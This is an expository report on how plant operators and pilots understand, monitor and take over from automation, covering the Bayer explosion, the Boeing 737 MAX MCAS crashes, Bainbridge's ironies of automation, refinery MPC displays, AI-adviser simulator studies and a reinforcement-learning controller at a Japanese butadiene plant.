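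The circulation interlock was bypassed for a different reason. A contractor had disabled it while installing the new DCS, and nobody restored it. More formal training on the screens might have helped an operator notice, but a PSSR is a more reliable way to catch such a mistake because part of its purpose is to confirm that safety functions are switched on. In its causal analysis, the CSB traces this bypass to a PSSR that did not ensure the safety systems were ready.

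Poor operator training contributed less directly, through the solvent ratio. Too much MIBK relative to hexane kept the methomyl dissolved, so it passed through the centrifuge and ended up in the waste. Operators opened the centrifuge and found no crystals. This could mean that the reactor was making no methomyl, which would have left little for the residue treater to handle, or that the solvent ratio was wrong and the waste was dangerously concentrated. Samples taken over two days contained up to 4% methomyl, eight times the operating limit, which pointed to the solvent ratio, but the crew continued to believe that the reactor was making none.

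Operators said they had been guessing some numbers, including the ratio. The CSB links the wrong ratio to unfamiliar units and inadequate training, but also to the missing valve, the broken valve and an unstable distillation column. It does not estimate how much each contributed. On the column, it says only that operators with comprehensive DCS training "might have recognized the problem much sooner". Elsewhere it is less cautious, listing inadequate training among the causes of the accident. Its chairman said in the 2011 press release that Bayer could have prevented the deaths with adequate training, a thorough equipment checkout and strict adherence to startup procedures, but he did not say that training alone would have been enough.

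The CSB concluded that with proper shift handovers the accident "most likely would not have occurred", but it makes no comparable claim about training on the new screens. The night crew had not told the day crew that the vessel was filling, so the day shift's outside operator did not take the daily sample from it. Later, a day-shift operator who was busy helping a colleague did not pass on a lab result showing too much methomyl.

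The evidence indicates that inadequate training contributed to the explosion by leaving operators less able to notice the wrong ratio. The failed PSSR is more strongly connected to the explosion, since a proper one could have found the missing valve, the broken valve and the disabled circulation interlock before any chemicals entered. Operators were already in the habit of bypassing the temperature interlock before the new DCS arrived, and a proper PSSR might still have missed this. The 2005 hazard analysis team missed it because it assumed that operators followed the procedures and that the interlocks stayed on. An operator on the review team could have corrected both assumptions.

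### What Bayer could have told its operators

The Siemens system was conventional, and engineers had configured its displays and control functions. Without doing any research, someone at Bayer or its contractors could have worked out the correct solvent ratio in the new units, written the missing conversion charts and shown operators how to trace an alarm across the screens. Operators guessed the amounts, but the plant could have given them this information before the startup.

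The engineers were also unaware of one way the system behaved. About 12 minutes before the explosion, circulation through the vessel suddenly stopped. Bayer later found that an undocumented change during the upgrade made the valves to the heater and the cooler close at the same time when the controls switched from heating to cooling. Bayer and the CSB both concluded that this did not cause the explosion, because full cooling could not have stopped the reaction by then. But because the change was undocumented, no briefing could have warned operators about it.

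The CSB considered this a fault that Bayer should have found before the restart. An engineer could have found it by reading the control program or by testing the switch from heating to cooling. In a learned controller, the same fault would probably show up only in a test that happened to include that switch.

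## The Boeing 737 MAX and a control function left out of pilot training

Boeing built a flight control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) into its 737 MAX but did not describe it in the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the planes crashed after MCAS responded to false sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people. Unlike a learned controller, MCAS was conventional software that followed a rule and a table of values set by engineers, so Boeing could have told pilots exactly what it did. The case is relevant to plants because regulators relied on an incomplete account of how the plane's controls had changed when they judged how much training pilots needed.

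### How MCAS worked

The MAX had larger engines than the previous model, the 737 Next Generation (NG). Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when this angle is too high. According to the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing designed MCAS to keep the plane's handling consistent with that of earlier 737s.

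*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how MCAS worked. MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted. If the angle of attack passed a threshold that depended on speed, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Once the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved it back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

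The plane had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but one sensor was enough to trigger MCAS. On the Lion Air plane that crashed in 2018, MCAS got its data only from a faulty sensor, according to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator. When a sensor is stuck at a high reading, lowering the nose does not bring the measured angle down, so MCAS did not move the stabilizer back and kept pushing the nose down.

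### A change after the safety analysis

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests showed that the plane also behaved unacceptably when approaching a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover low speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, traces the change through successive versions of the software requirements. Revision C contained only high-speed values, Revision D added low-speed ones, and the FAA certified the plane with Revision E. Boeing did not update its written safety analysis after Revision C because it considered high speed the critical case.

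In his covering letter, the team's chair described MCAS as growing from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". Boeing told the NTSB that after deciding on the low-speed revision in March 2016, it had pilots reassess the hazards in a motion simulator, and that the hazard rating stayed the same. But the joint team found no documented safety analysis of anything after Revision C, so people who relied on the documents would have read about the earlier, milder function.

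### Level B

Airline pilots who move between variants of the same plane train on the differences, much as a plant operator might receive a difference briefing. The FAA's Advisory Circular 120-53B grades this training by how much practice it involves:

| Level | Typical method |
|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or manual page |
| B | A lecture or computer course |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces particular systems |
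| D | Practice on a device that can be flown through maneuvers |
| E | A full flight simulator or the plane itself |

The MAX received level B training, so a pilot qualified on the NG could move to it after a computer course, without a simulator session. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, lists level B as a design objective. Boeing therefore had that training level in mind while it was still changing the controls.

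The FAA worried that the many small differences from the NG might together require more than level B training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for considering them together and that the circular did not require it. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument on January 26, 2016, about two months before Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speed.

Around the time of Revision D, Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew manual. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, no formal process ensured that specialists in certification, operations and human factors agreed to the removal. The FAA board evaluating Boeing's training program was therefore not fully aware of MCAS. The joint team thought it reasonable to conclude that the board would not have known its information was insufficient. Other FAA staff had heard about MCAS, but the information had reached separate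 groups in fragments.

### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air MAX received a replacement sensor that was off by 21 degrees, and the installation test did not detect the error. On the next flight, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, the displays showed that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and MCAS kept lowering the nose. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the motor that moved the stabilizer. The captain did so, then restored the power, but the problem returned and he cut the power again. He landed safely but did not mention the shaking column or the power cutoff in his log entry.

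The next day, a different crew flew the plane as flight 610, with the same fault. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement, but only partly countered the last few, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later, the FAA ordered a flight manual change describing the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading. It instructed crews to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which was to cut electric power to the stabilizer and leave it off. On March 10, 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced a similar fault and apparently cut the power. But the stabilizer was still set nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that they restored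 the power shortly before impact and that MCAS lowered the nose again. All 157 people on board died.

After cutting power to the stabilizer's electric motor, the crew had to move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the wheel becomes harder to turn at higher speeds and when the stabilizer is further out of position. Simulator exercises covered a runaway stabilizer but did not specifically cover this effect. The difficulty of turning the wheel may explain why the Ethiopian crew restored the power, although flight data cannot establish their reasons.

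### What Boeing assumed pilots would do

Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic". The rating relied on the assumption that pilots would readily recognize the stabilizer's movement, counter it with the normal controls, promptly reset the stabilizer to relieve the force on the column, and follow the procedures they had memorized. The NTSB notes that these assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

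Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but it started the test with the stabilizer already moving as MCAS would move it and did not simulate a failed sensor. The pilots saw the nose drop and felt the column grow heavy, but the column did not shake and they got no airspeed or altitude alerts. A real sensor failure produced all of these effects at once. The test therefore showed how pilots dealt with a moving stabilizer when little else was wrong, which is much easier to diagnose.

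The assumed response time was also poorly supported. FAA guidance often allows one second for a pilot to recognize a failure and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move just over one degree, which Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome. On the accident flights, the first movements lasted nine or ten seconds, or about 2.4 to 2.7 degrees at that rate. The joint team found no studies supporting the FAA's figures, which were written for test pilots who know what failure is coming. The team cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

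Boeing also concluded that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than a single activation, because it assumed that pilots would reset the stabilizer each time. According to the joint team, Boeing went against its own instructions for safe design by relying on pilots before trying to remove the hazard from the design.

The NTSB's chairman said in a press release that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected. This is well supported, because the pilots' responses differed on all three flights and none matched the assumptions. The alerts' contribution is harder to determine, because both Lion Air crews faced a burst of alerts and a function nobody had told them about, and the two effects cannot be separated on those flights. The NTSB also relied on preliminary accident reports and did not analyze the pilots' actions.

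The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked that Boeing and other manufacturers reassess hazards where they had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and that they consider every alert that could accompany the failure. It also called for validated methods of testing such assumptions and for displays that show crews which action is most urgent.

### Before the plane flew again

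The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and lifted the order in November 2020. The FAA's review of the redesign (2021) lists MCAS's use of a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The revised software compares both sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree too much. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer so far that pilots cannot hold the nose up with the column.

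Pilots also had to train in a full flight simulator before flying the MAX. They practiced handling a runaway stabilizer, using the manual trim wheel, and responding to a false angle-of-attack reading at takeoff and the alerts it causes. The computer course alone was no longer enough, even though the revised MCAS required less of the crew than the original.

### Would more detail have confused the pilots?

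One can reasonably argue for leaving functions out of a manual, because pilots have limited time and memory and a function that works in the background needs no action from them. If it fails, they can respond to the symptoms. Boeing made the related argument that differences from the NG might confuse pilots when it sought exemptions from newer design rules, including those on crew alerts. The first Lion Air crew's experience offers some support for leaving functions out, since they used a general procedure to stop MCAS without knowing that MCAS existed.

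But that crew had a third pilot to help, and they restored the power once before leaving it off. The crew of flight 610 stopped MCAS by extending the flaps but then retracted them, perhaps because their manual didn't explain why extending them had worked. Pilots needed to know that MCAS operated only with the flaps retracted, that one bad sensor could trigger it repeatedly, and which alerts would appear at the same time. A short paragraph could have told them this without the table of values. Boeing's concern about confusion also depended on MAX pilots being experienced on the NG, but the first officer of flight 302 had gone straight to the MAX.

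Boeing's manual also described an alert that should appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on about 200 of some 250 planes delivered by November 2018. Boeing had known about the fault since August 2017. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, one employee proposed a bulletin to tell pilots, and a colleague preferred a notice to airlines because the fault was not considered a safety issue. Boeing sent neither. Indonesian investigators concluded that the missing alert and the lack of information about it reduced the flight 610 crew's awareness of their situation.

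The record therefore supports omitting engineering detail from pilot training, but not omitting a function that can act against the crew. It doesn't show that a written description of the function would have prevented either crash. Euronews (2019) reported that Indonesia's final report blamed design flaws and maintenance problems as well as inadequate training, and the Ethiopian crash happened after the FAA had changed the written procedure. The joint team gives an earlier example of the limits of written procedures. After a 2005 crash, the FAA required 737 crews to put on oxygen masks whenever a certain warning horn sounded. An FAA inspector later watched a crew hear the horn and leave their masks off. The FAA then required crews to brief the procedure before the first flight of each day.

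### Briefings and assumed responses in a plant

A plant can repeat Boeing's mistake with a much simpler controller. Suppose it assesses an update to the distillation column's level controller and briefs every shift that the controller can move the bottoms valve by at most 5 percentage points a minute. During final testing, the engineers raise that limit to 15. The training records are complete, but they describe a controller the plant will not run. The plant should reopen the briefing whenever the controller or its operating envelope changes after the review. This is easier if each approval names the exact version and limits it covers, and if nobody can delete a line from the briefing unless someone from operations agrees.

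Plants also need to test whether operators can respond as expected. If the hazard review assumes that a board operator will switch to the fallback before the level reaches 70%, a simulator test should begin with the likely cause, such as a stuck level transmitter, and include every alarm that would follow. The people tested should be ordinary shift operators who don't know which failure is coming. If they need four minutes and the level reaches 70% in three, another briefing is unlikely to make them fast enough, and the plant needs an interlock or a tighter operating envelope.

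A plant with a learned controller would have to repeat the simulator test after each model update, because the new version may respond differently to the same false reading.

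## Control-room studies of automation that operators cannot follow

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people who supervise automatic control are often badly placed to take over from it. Her main subject was process plants. She argued from earlier studies and reported no experiment of her own.

### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator usually still has to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced. Bainbridge argues that automation makes both jobs harder.

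Experienced operators can move a process to a new level by hand with few adjustments, and it settles smoothly, whereas novices make it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may control the process like a novice. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people build it by acting and seeing the result. An operator who has to take over suddenly also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, which a sudden takeover does not allow. Takeovers usually happen when something is wrong with the process, so they demand more skill than usual from an operator who has had little practice.

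Studies of attention had found that even highly motivated people cannot stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens, so plants rely on alarms. Even a perfectly attentive operator could not check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because plants install computers to weigh more variables, faster and more precisely, than a person can. Operators can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. If the plant automated those decisions because human judgment was inadequate, operators have little basis for judging them, and Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task".

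That conclusion does not hold for all monitoring. An operator who cannot tell whether the bottoms valve should open by 8 points or 9 can still see that the level has reached 66% while the valve is shut. However, Bainbridge points out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If the bottoms line slowly clogs, the controller opens the valve a little further each hour and the level stays at 50%, climbing only once the valve is fully open. She therefore wanted automatic systems to detect unusual movements and to fail obviously. A neural network policy does not meet her requirement that, where a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer use methods and a pace the person can follow, even if that is less efficient.

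Bainbridge's advice on training applies to controllers that engineers cannot fully describe. "No one can be taught about unknown properties of the system", she wrote, but people can practice solving problems with the information they have. An instructor can use a simulator to stage rare faults that the trainee has never seen. Practice in following written procedures is not enough, because procedures cannot cover every event and operators have to handle the ones they leave out. Bainbridge also suggests a short period of manual control in each shift. She concludes that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators rarely have to step in.

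### Predicting, noticing and taking over

A display or a training course can help operators predict what a controller will do, notice that it is failing, or take over from it. On the distillation column, predicting the controller means knowing that it will open the bottoms valve when the feed rises, and roughly how far. Noticing a failure means recognizing that a shut valve is abnormal when the level is 66% and rising. Taking over means bringing the level back to 50% by hand without making it swing.

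People can have one of these abilities without the others. The first Lion Air crew stopped MCAS without knowing it existed, and an engineer who can predict every output of a controller may be poor at running the column by hand. Noticing requires some prediction, since an operator has to know what normal control looks like, but a rough range is often enough. A plant can take that range from test records even if nobody can explain the controller's policy.

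### Model predictive control in refineries

Model predictive control (MPC) was hard for refinery operators to predict, even though engineers had written its rules. *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, describes a refinery system in which the controller keeps 20 to 30 controlled variables at setpoints or within limits. It adjusts six to eight manipulated variables, typically valves, and allows for two or three disturbances, such as air temperature, that it can measure but not control.

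*Multivariable Process Matrix Display and Methods Regarding Same* (2001), a patent document on an MPC display, describes how the controller calculates each move. An optimizer first finds the best steady state for the process, and a second program then plans a smooth path toward that state. The path may contain 60 to 120 future moves for one variable.

An operator watching the valves sees only the combined result. In a sample table from the MIT slides, the level in one vessel has gains of 12, −8, −2 and 6.9 for four manipulated variables. A gain is how much a controlled variable eventually changes when a manipulated variable rises by one unit. If the controller raises the variable with a gain of 12 by 1 unit and the one with a gain of −8 by 1.5 units, their effects on the level cancel out. Two valves have then moved without changing the level, perhaps to correct a temperature elsewhere or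 save on utility costs.

The displays of the time made it hard to find the reason. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) carried out a cognitive task analysis, a study of what people need to notice, work out and decide in a job. They found that tables of numbers spread over several pages did not effectively help operators monitor, diagnose or control MPC. One such page in the MIT slides lists a temperature's current value (579.3), predicted value (579.36), future value (579.38) and steady-state value (581.36) among limits, weights and ramp rates. Operators had to compare the values in their heads. According to the patent document, the frequent users of the table of gains were generally process engineers, not operators.

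Operators who cannot follow an MPC system can still restrict it. They can turn it off, take individual variables out of its control or change its limits. If they set a valve's high and low limits close together, the controller can hardly move that valve. If they do this to enough valves, the controller is still on but can adjust almost nothing.

Board operators at Tesoro's Mandan refinery in North Dakota turned off most of the MPC system, according to a control engineer's account reported in Control Global (2007). The refinery commissioned the system on its crude oil unit in 2001, and it ran for about a year, until changes to the distillation section left its predictive models a poor match for the process. The operators seem to have been right to distrust it, which suggests that people can notice that a controller is performing badly without following its calculations. The account does not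 explain how they noticed or how long it took. The case is also the reverse of a model update, because the process changed while the models stayed the same.

The Chemical Engineer's *Switching off* lists several possible reasons why operators disagree with an advanced controller. The controller may be right, in which case the operators need training. It may lack information the operators have, such as which limits matter most, or one of its models may be wrong or missing. The article advises designers to ask several shift operators how they run the unit by hand. A plant that treats every disagreement as a training problem could end up training people to accept a faulty model.

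The redesigned display in the MIT slides replaces many of the numbers with gauges. Each gauge shows a variable's current value against the limits set by operators and engineers. Symbols show whether the controller is trying to raise the variable, lower it or return it to a resting value, and another mark shows when a valve is fully open or closed. Operators can also try a "what-if" change. The patent document describes a similar display, with gauges beside the rows and columns of the gain table. This display also compares the number of manipulated variables still available with the number of controlled variables that are at a limit or tied to a setpoint. If six valves are free and seven variables need to be held, the controller generally cannot hold all seven.

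The gain table and the what-if function help operators predict what the controller will do, and the mark for a fully open valve helps them notice when the controller can't open it any further, but none of these features gives them practice in taking over. In Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC*, a practitioner observes that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move each variable once MPC is out of service. The practitioner considers realistic simulators the best remedy but too expensive for most users and hard to maintain.

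Guerlain and colleagues present their work as a design case study, and their task analysis supports the diagnosis that the old displays were inadequate. They also conclude that a good interface can improve understanding of how the automation works, but neither their abstract nor the MIT slides give error rates or response times for people using the new display. The case is therefore better evidence of what operators lacked than of how much the redesign helped. The redesign would also be hard to copy for a learned controller. The designers could draw the gauges and the table because MPC has explicit limits, an explicit objective and a model with gains. A neural network policy has no such table, and an engineer could only estimate how it responds around particular operating conditions.

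### Taking over in a simulated formaldehyde plant

Controlled experiments provide firmer numbers, mainly on how people take over from automation. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 volunteers to run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The volunteers, whose average age was 25, were chemical engineering master's students and some staff who knew the process, not working board operators. The researchers split them into four equal groups and analyzed the results of 87.

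One group worked with unfiltered alarms and paper procedures. A second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, a third had filtered alarms and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both plus an AI adviser. The adviser detected faults early, warned of their consequences and displayed a shortened set of steps for the current situation.

Each participant dealt with three faults. In the simplest, automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow backup while regulating the pump. The hardest was a cooling fault that set off a flood of alarms. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, by which time the researchers assumed a field operator would have fixed the cooling system.

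Filtering the alarms made the most difference during the alarm flood. Participants with filtered alarms failed less often than those with unfiltered alarms (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002), although their settings were less accurate. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if filtering had no effect. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen made little difference. Amazu and colleagues ran 31 tests on that comparison, and three gave p-values below 0.05, when one or two could be expected to do so by chance.

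The next table compares participants who had the AI adviser with those who had the same alarms and on-screen procedures without it.

| Measure | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Cooling fault with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first manual action | Shorter | Shorter | No clear difference (p = 0.153) |
| Time to recover | Shorter | Shorter | Not applicable |
| Number of alarms | Fewer | Fewer (p = 0.008) | No clear difference (p = 0.386) |
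| Accuracy of the setting | No clear difference (p = 0.202) | Better (p = 0.001) | No clear difference (p = 0.629) |
| Consequences for the plant | No difference (p = 1) | Better (p = 0.004) | No clear difference (p = 0.276) |
| Error rate | No difference (p = 1) | No difference (p = 1) | No clear difference (p = 0.176) |

The adviser made people faster in the two simpler situations, but it did not clearly reduce the error rate in any of the three. With 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit during the alarm flood. Amazu and colleagues caution against relying too much on such systems in complex situations.

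Bainbridge expected people who follow advice to react more slowly than people who can work out the actions themselves. The faster reactions in this experiment do not refute her, because the people in the comparison group were inexperienced and were reading procedures. Skilled operators might have gained less from the adviser, or lost time checking its advice.

The experiment measured how well people took over after conventional equipment had failed. The time to the first manual action includes the time taken to notice the fault, and the adviser helped them detect it, so a shorter time does not show better understanding. The researchers tried to predict from the plant's logs which participants would succeed, which is different from measuring whether participants could predict what a controller would do.

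### Advice from a learned policy

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the adviser worked. A probabilistic model built from expert knowledge identified the fault, selected the relevant step of the procedure and gave a range for any setting that the operator had to enter. A reinforcement-learning policy, used in advisory mode, then suggested an exact value. The range served as a simple operating envelope for the policy. The screen showed the suggested value only if it lay within the range, and otherwise showed the range alone. With a range of 40% to 50%, for example, participants would see a suggestion of 46% but not one of 57%.

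Abbas and colleagues report 47 participants, but the group sizes they give, 25 with the adviser and 23 without, add up to 48. The simulator, faults and forms of support match those in the later paper, and several researchers worked on both. The two papers probably share participants, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

On average across the three faults, participants with the adviser acted and recovered faster, set controls more accurately and had fewer alarms. The two groups were nearly the same in whether they recovered the plant and in the consequences. The group without the adviser scored higher on overall performance, but in the later paper, overall performance was better with the adviser in the two simpler situations. The difference may be because the average across all three faults includes the alarm flood.

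Questionnaires indicated that the adviser lowered workload but also lowered situational awareness, or understanding of what was happening in the plant. The abstract, however, reports that awareness increased. That claim may be based on a different result. Among people who had the adviser, those who acknowledged its suggestions more often scored higher on one awareness measure. Because this is a correlation within one group, the comparison between groups is better evidence of the adviser's effect.

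Eye tracking showed that people with the adviser looked more at its suggestions than at the written procedure. Some followed the adviser alone, but others used only the procedures or checked one against the other. People who departed further from the suggested values tended to take longer to recover.

Abbas and colleagues treated the policy's suggestions as optimal and so counted departures from them as participant errors. This is a reasonable way to measure how well people use good advice, but it cannot show whether they would notice bad advice. To test that, experimenters would have to include some wrong suggestions within the permitted range and count how often participants rejected them. Neither paper compared an old version of the adviser with a new one, so neither tested a model update.

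## Learned controllers in service at a butadiene plant and in commercial cooling

A learned controller has operated two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, since January 2022, except during maintenance shutdowns. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. JSR Corporation owned the plant until April 2022, when ENEOS bought the business and formed ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, which makes control systems, supplied the controller. The detailed accounts of it come from Yokogawa and its customer.

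### Two valves on a butadiene column

Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as some of the substances mixed with it, so the column that separates them needs a steady liquid level and careful heating. Operators can heat it with waste heat, which is almost free but varies with the weather, or with steam, which is expensive. *AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious* (Koul, 2022) quotes a Yokogawa manager's explanation that relying on waste heat can push the product out of specification, while relying on ordinary energy gives up the savings.

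Before the project, operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global report on a 2026 conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. The plant had tried and failed to automate the job with its DCS and with advanced process control, a family of methods that includes MPC. Sakura said the company did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked well.

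The controller uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The controller learned on a simulation of the plant. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute, considers reward design the key to the method because it lets engineers build in what they know about controlling the process. Yokogawa (2022) lists "explainable operation" among the algorithm's benefits but does not describe what explanation an operator would receive.

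The project team first compared the resulting policy with past operating data to check whether it kept control stable and how it handled problems. They then ran it on live data and checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If a version's behavior was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, the team returned to the simulator to refine it. Existing interlocks stayed in place, and the team planned how to respond if the controller malfunctioned.

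### Six months in advisory mode

For six months, operators reviewed the controller's proposed valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. Sakura said this long review "helped operators understand and trust the model", but Control Global does not report how anyone measured understanding or trust, or how many proposals the operators rejected.

The number of rejections matters because advisory mode tests a controller only on the proposals that people accept. If the controller proposes opening a valve by 10 percentage points and the operator opens it by 4, the column responds to the operator's choice, and nobody sees what 10 points would have done or what the controller would have proposed next. Six months of good results in advisory mode can therefore leave some of the controller's more unusual behavior untested.

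Advisory mode also adds work for operators. Google's data centers began using an advisory system for cooling in 2016. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. But they also said carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and Google later let the system act directly. The extra burden was probably smaller at Yokkaichi, since operators there were already setting the two valves by hand every 15 minutes.

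### Phone calls during the 35-day test

The controller directly controlled the valves from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Sakura said it ran for all 840 hours without a manual takeover or any off-specification product.

Despite those results, operators were uneasy about the controller. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's production team recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop it. He says they were nervous because "the AI could do things with the valves that they had not thought of". Yokogawa interviewed four people from the team, including its manager and deputy manager, so this is a colleague's account and may omit some of the operators' worries.

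The calls came after the six months in advisory mode, so that period had not prepared operators for everything the controller would do. Operators asked even though Sakura said they could stop the controller, and another answer in the interview is that the plant can "simply stop the AI" if things go wrong. They may have been reluctant to end a test of continuous running, or unable to tell whether an odd valve movement was a fault. Yokogawa does not report what they were told, but since nobody took over during the test, they presumably left the controller on each time.

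A plant could decide part of this in advance. The team said the controller operates within 5% of the target level. An operator who sees a strange valve movement while the level is 1% from target has some reason to wait, but if the level is 6% from target and still moving away, the operator should take over. The plant can teach that rule and make clear that operators don't need permission to follow it, even if no engineer can explain the valve movement. The rule would miss a fault masked by the controller's compensation, as in Bainbridge's argument, so operators would also need a warning sign based on valve position.

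According to the team, operators now feel comfortable leaving the valves to the controller, and one team member put its reliability at 100%. These statements are evidence that operators accept the controller, but they do not show that operators can predict its next action or recognize a bad one. Operators can come to accept a controller by watching it work well for long enough.

The team said that humans can gain know-how by watching the controller do things they would never have thought of. Google's operators similarly learned to spread the cooling load. Such know-how is more about the equipment than the controller. It could help an operator run the column by hand, but it may not help them judge the next version of the controller.

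### The April 2022 version

After the test, the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. Yokogawa reports that an updated model, which it describes as more stable than the first, took over in April 2022. It had modified the model using data analyses from the plant and information about how the controller had behaved. This discrete update came at a restart, when operators would expect to hear about changes.

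However, Yokogawa (2023) lists as a benefit that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after the plant was modified during the shutdown. In the same press release, Matsubara describes the model as working "as is" after maintenance. The two accounts may be compatible, because the old model might have worked on the modified plant before Yokogawa replaced it, or "same" might refer to the general design rather than the fitted parameters. Neither account gives a version number or lists the differences, so an outsider cannot tell whether operators returned from the shutdown to a new policy or the old one.

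The operators may have known the details of the April version, but Yokogawa's accounts and Control Global's report don't mention what they were told about it, whether they practiced with it, or whether it went through another advisory period. Slides by JSR and Yokogawa on the website of Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) (JSR, 2022) date from March 25, before the new version started.

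METI's casebook on new technology for industrial safety, *スマート保安事例集*, offers some evidence about how the project treated its field staff, though it also predates the April version. Yokogawa and JSR reported holding a workshop for everyone with a stake in the project. They said they told staff about the extra work as well as the benefits, and addressed worries one by one, such as whether the new way of working would affect product quality. They believe users have to know what a system can and cannot do. That is good advice for introducing a controller, but the casebook does not show what anyone told the operators about an update.

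It would have been useful for such a briefing to include the range in which the level normally moves. The team hopes to tighten this range from 5% to about 2% on either side of the target. If a future version achieves this, a level 4% from target, which is now normal, will be a sign of trouble. Engineers could tell operators this in one sentence, even if they could not explain the new policy.

### Going back to manual control or an earlier model

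The team said that operators can stop the controller and return to normal DCS operation, and that the plant can "go right back to our current model" if a new model under development doesn't work.

Returning to the DCS means that an operator adjusts these two valves by hand, as before, because the DCS had never controlled them automatically in a satisfactory way. After years of automatic control, some operators will be out of practice, and newer ones may never have done it. The team said that a human cannot operate both valves at the same time. None of the published accounts mentions regular practice in manual control.

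In METI's casebook, Kansai Electric Power describes a precaution against a similar loss of skill. When the company writes new manuals for automated work, it notes the finer points of the job as well as the steps, so that staff who rely on black-box technology can still work without it. At Yokkaichi, such notes might record which valve experienced operators moved first when rain cooled the column, and what they watched afterward. Notes cannot replace practice, and a plant has to write them while its operators still remember these details.

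Going back to an earlier model avoids manual control but is in effect another update. Operators who have adjusted to the new version would have to return to their old expectations, and they need to know which version is running. The older model may also suit the plant less well if equipment has changed since engineers last used it. A plant that keeps an old model as a fallback should therefore retest it after each major process change.

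### How far to trust the Yokkaichi accounts

Yokogawa sells the controller, and ENEOS Materials' reputation depends partly on it. Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant* (2022) largely restates the companies' announcement. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's 2026 report, and the speaker was the customer. Both articles add detail, but neither is an independent check on the controller's performance.

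The basic facts are still credible because two named companies have described the same column, dates and method for four years, and a plant would have little reason to keep a controller that repeatedly disrupted its product quality. The claim that steam use fell by about 40% compared with manual control is harder to assess because the companies have not published the data. Sakura says the controller has run for more than four years without model-related problems, but this depends on what he counts as a problem, and Control Global does not report how many versions ran in that time.

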